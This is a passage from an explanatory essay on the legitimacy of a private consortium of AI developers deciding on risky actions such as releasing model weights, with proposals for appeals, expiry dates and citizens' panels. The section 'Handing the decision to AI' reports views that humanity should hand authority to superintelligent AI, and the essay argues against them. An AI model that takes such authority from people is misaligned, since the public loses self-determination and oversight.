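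The two positions are compatible if "ultimately" allows a private arrangement until governments are ready. By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but its June principle would rule out a consortium that claimed permanent authority. OpenAI has also called the present situation, in which frontier labs largely set their own rules, a "fragmented system of private governance".

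The best argument for a temporary consortium is that no public body is ready to make these decisions well, and each developer already makes them alone. A joint procedure seems to take power only from the companies, which can consent to it. The idea also has some backing from elected politicians. Bores and four other state legislators asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework, which they said should be independently verifiable and should not replace government action. They were speaking for themselves, though, and no legislature had voted on the request.

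The argument is right about approvals but leaves out refusals. Now, a good action goes ahead if any one of the five developers favours it. Under a four-of-five rule, any two developers can block it and deny everyone the benefit. This is a new power over the public, and it would be greater if the group could force outsiders to comply.

Refusing to publish weights leaves the decision open, so a public authority set up two years later could still approve the release. This justifies a temporary refusal better than a permanent one, and later approval doesn't help a patient who dies while waiting.

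Critics also worry that a private consortium would delay proper regulation by making the problem look solved. How much harm this would do depends on how well the consortium works. Suppose one opportunity for a harmful action arises each year, the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and a good law would cut the chance of each harmful action to 1%. Without a consortium, the chance is 41% a year and the law arrives in two years. A consortium that cut the chance to 4.7% would prevent more harmful actions than it caused unless it delayed the law by more than about 20 years. One that cut the chance only to 30% would cause more than it prevented if it delayed the law by more than about nine months.

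Self-interest makes the weak version more likely. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If she is right, government enforcement is an option besides private decisions or no decisions, although liability after the event is a poor substitute for stopping an irreversible action.

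A consortium's most serious weakness is its lack of accountability. If a minister blocks a useful medicine for bad reasons, voters and courts can do something about it. If a consortium blocks it, patients can't vote out the members, whose shareholders may be pleased with the refusal. A temporary consortium therefore seems acceptable only for a few irreversible actions, and only if a public authority can take over the decision at any time.

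### Handing the decision to AI

A dispute in November 2026 raised the same question about AI systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman also argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

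Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

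The self-driving car argument relies entirely on results. In the running example, an AI judge with half a developer's typical error could match the four-of-five rule's 0.28% false approval rate while blocking 11% of good actions instead of 18%. Anyone who cared only about error rates would let it decide. Amodei's reply implies that lower error rates would not be enough to give it the right to decide, and the same reply counts against a consortium that defends its authority only by its expertise.

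Castro's distinction between tasks and governing is useful for a joint procedure, though the line isn't always clear. Running a test or forecasting an attack is a task whose output people can check. Casting the deciding vote on whether to expose the public to a risk is much closer to governing. But if the human voters always followed the AI's recommendation because they no longer understood the evidence, their votes would be a formality. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears losing understanding in this way more than he fears killer robots.

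### Making a private body more acceptable

Public members would bring in people with no stake in the launch, but a few seats would change little. If two public members joined the five developers and approval took five of the seven votes, any three developers could still block a release. If approval instead needed a majority of each group, the public members could block a dangerous action but could not approve a good one that most developers opposed. Public members would have some claim to represent the public if a legislature chose them, but would mainly be advisers if the companies did.

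**Published reasons** would make self-interested refusals easier to spot. The group should say what danger it found, what benefit it gave up and what evidence would change its mind, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It need not reveal how each developer voted, so a secret ballot could still protect small members from pressure.

**Appeals** matter most to people who lose a benefit when the group refuses an action, such as patients, or researchers who need the weights. They should be able to appeal to someone outside the group, who would check whether the decision was biased or ignored evidence, but would not estimate the risk again. An appeal against publishing weights is useless once they are published, so opponents need notice of an approval before it takes effect.

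**Expiry dates** help keep a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. A consortium's authority could end after two years unless a legislature renewed it. But if it ended suddenly, the members would go back to deciding separately, with the original 58% risk. The prospect of a sudden end would also give a developer that disliked a refusal a reason to lobby against renewal. Existing refusals should therefore stay in force for a few months after expiry while a public authority reviews them.

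**Citizens' panels** are the most promising way to represent people who can't all vote. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments. A panel of 100 people drawn in proportion to world population would include about four Americans. If 60% of an informed public would favour one answer, a random panel of 25 would have a majority for it 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 would 98% of the time.

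Ireland has used a panel of randomly chosen citizens to consider a difficult moral question. The 99 members of its Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the country's abortion ban and recommended changing it, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Five weekends is too long for an urgent release decision, and most panel members could not judge a technical test well.

A panel of the public could judge how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal, which is a question about values. If the panel said a false approval was three times as bad, and good and harmful proposals were equally common, the best voting rule for the five developers would be a simple majority if their errors were independent, or four of five if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Experts would estimate the correlation and assess each model.

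### An early experiment in public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. They wanted to compare the answers with Claude's constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic then used in training. Participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

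The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's constitution by roughly half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

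In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the experiment, but it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole. Lovely objects that such input is little more than "market research" because companies decide whether and how to use it, and that they ask people how they would adjust AI rather than whether to build it. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but that he would not involve them yet because legislatures are so slow.

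The participants in 2023 had already answered, so speed was hardly the obstacle, but they had no right to have their answer followed. If the five developers ask a panel how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, they should commit, before hearing its answer, to using it or at least to publishing their reasons for not using it.
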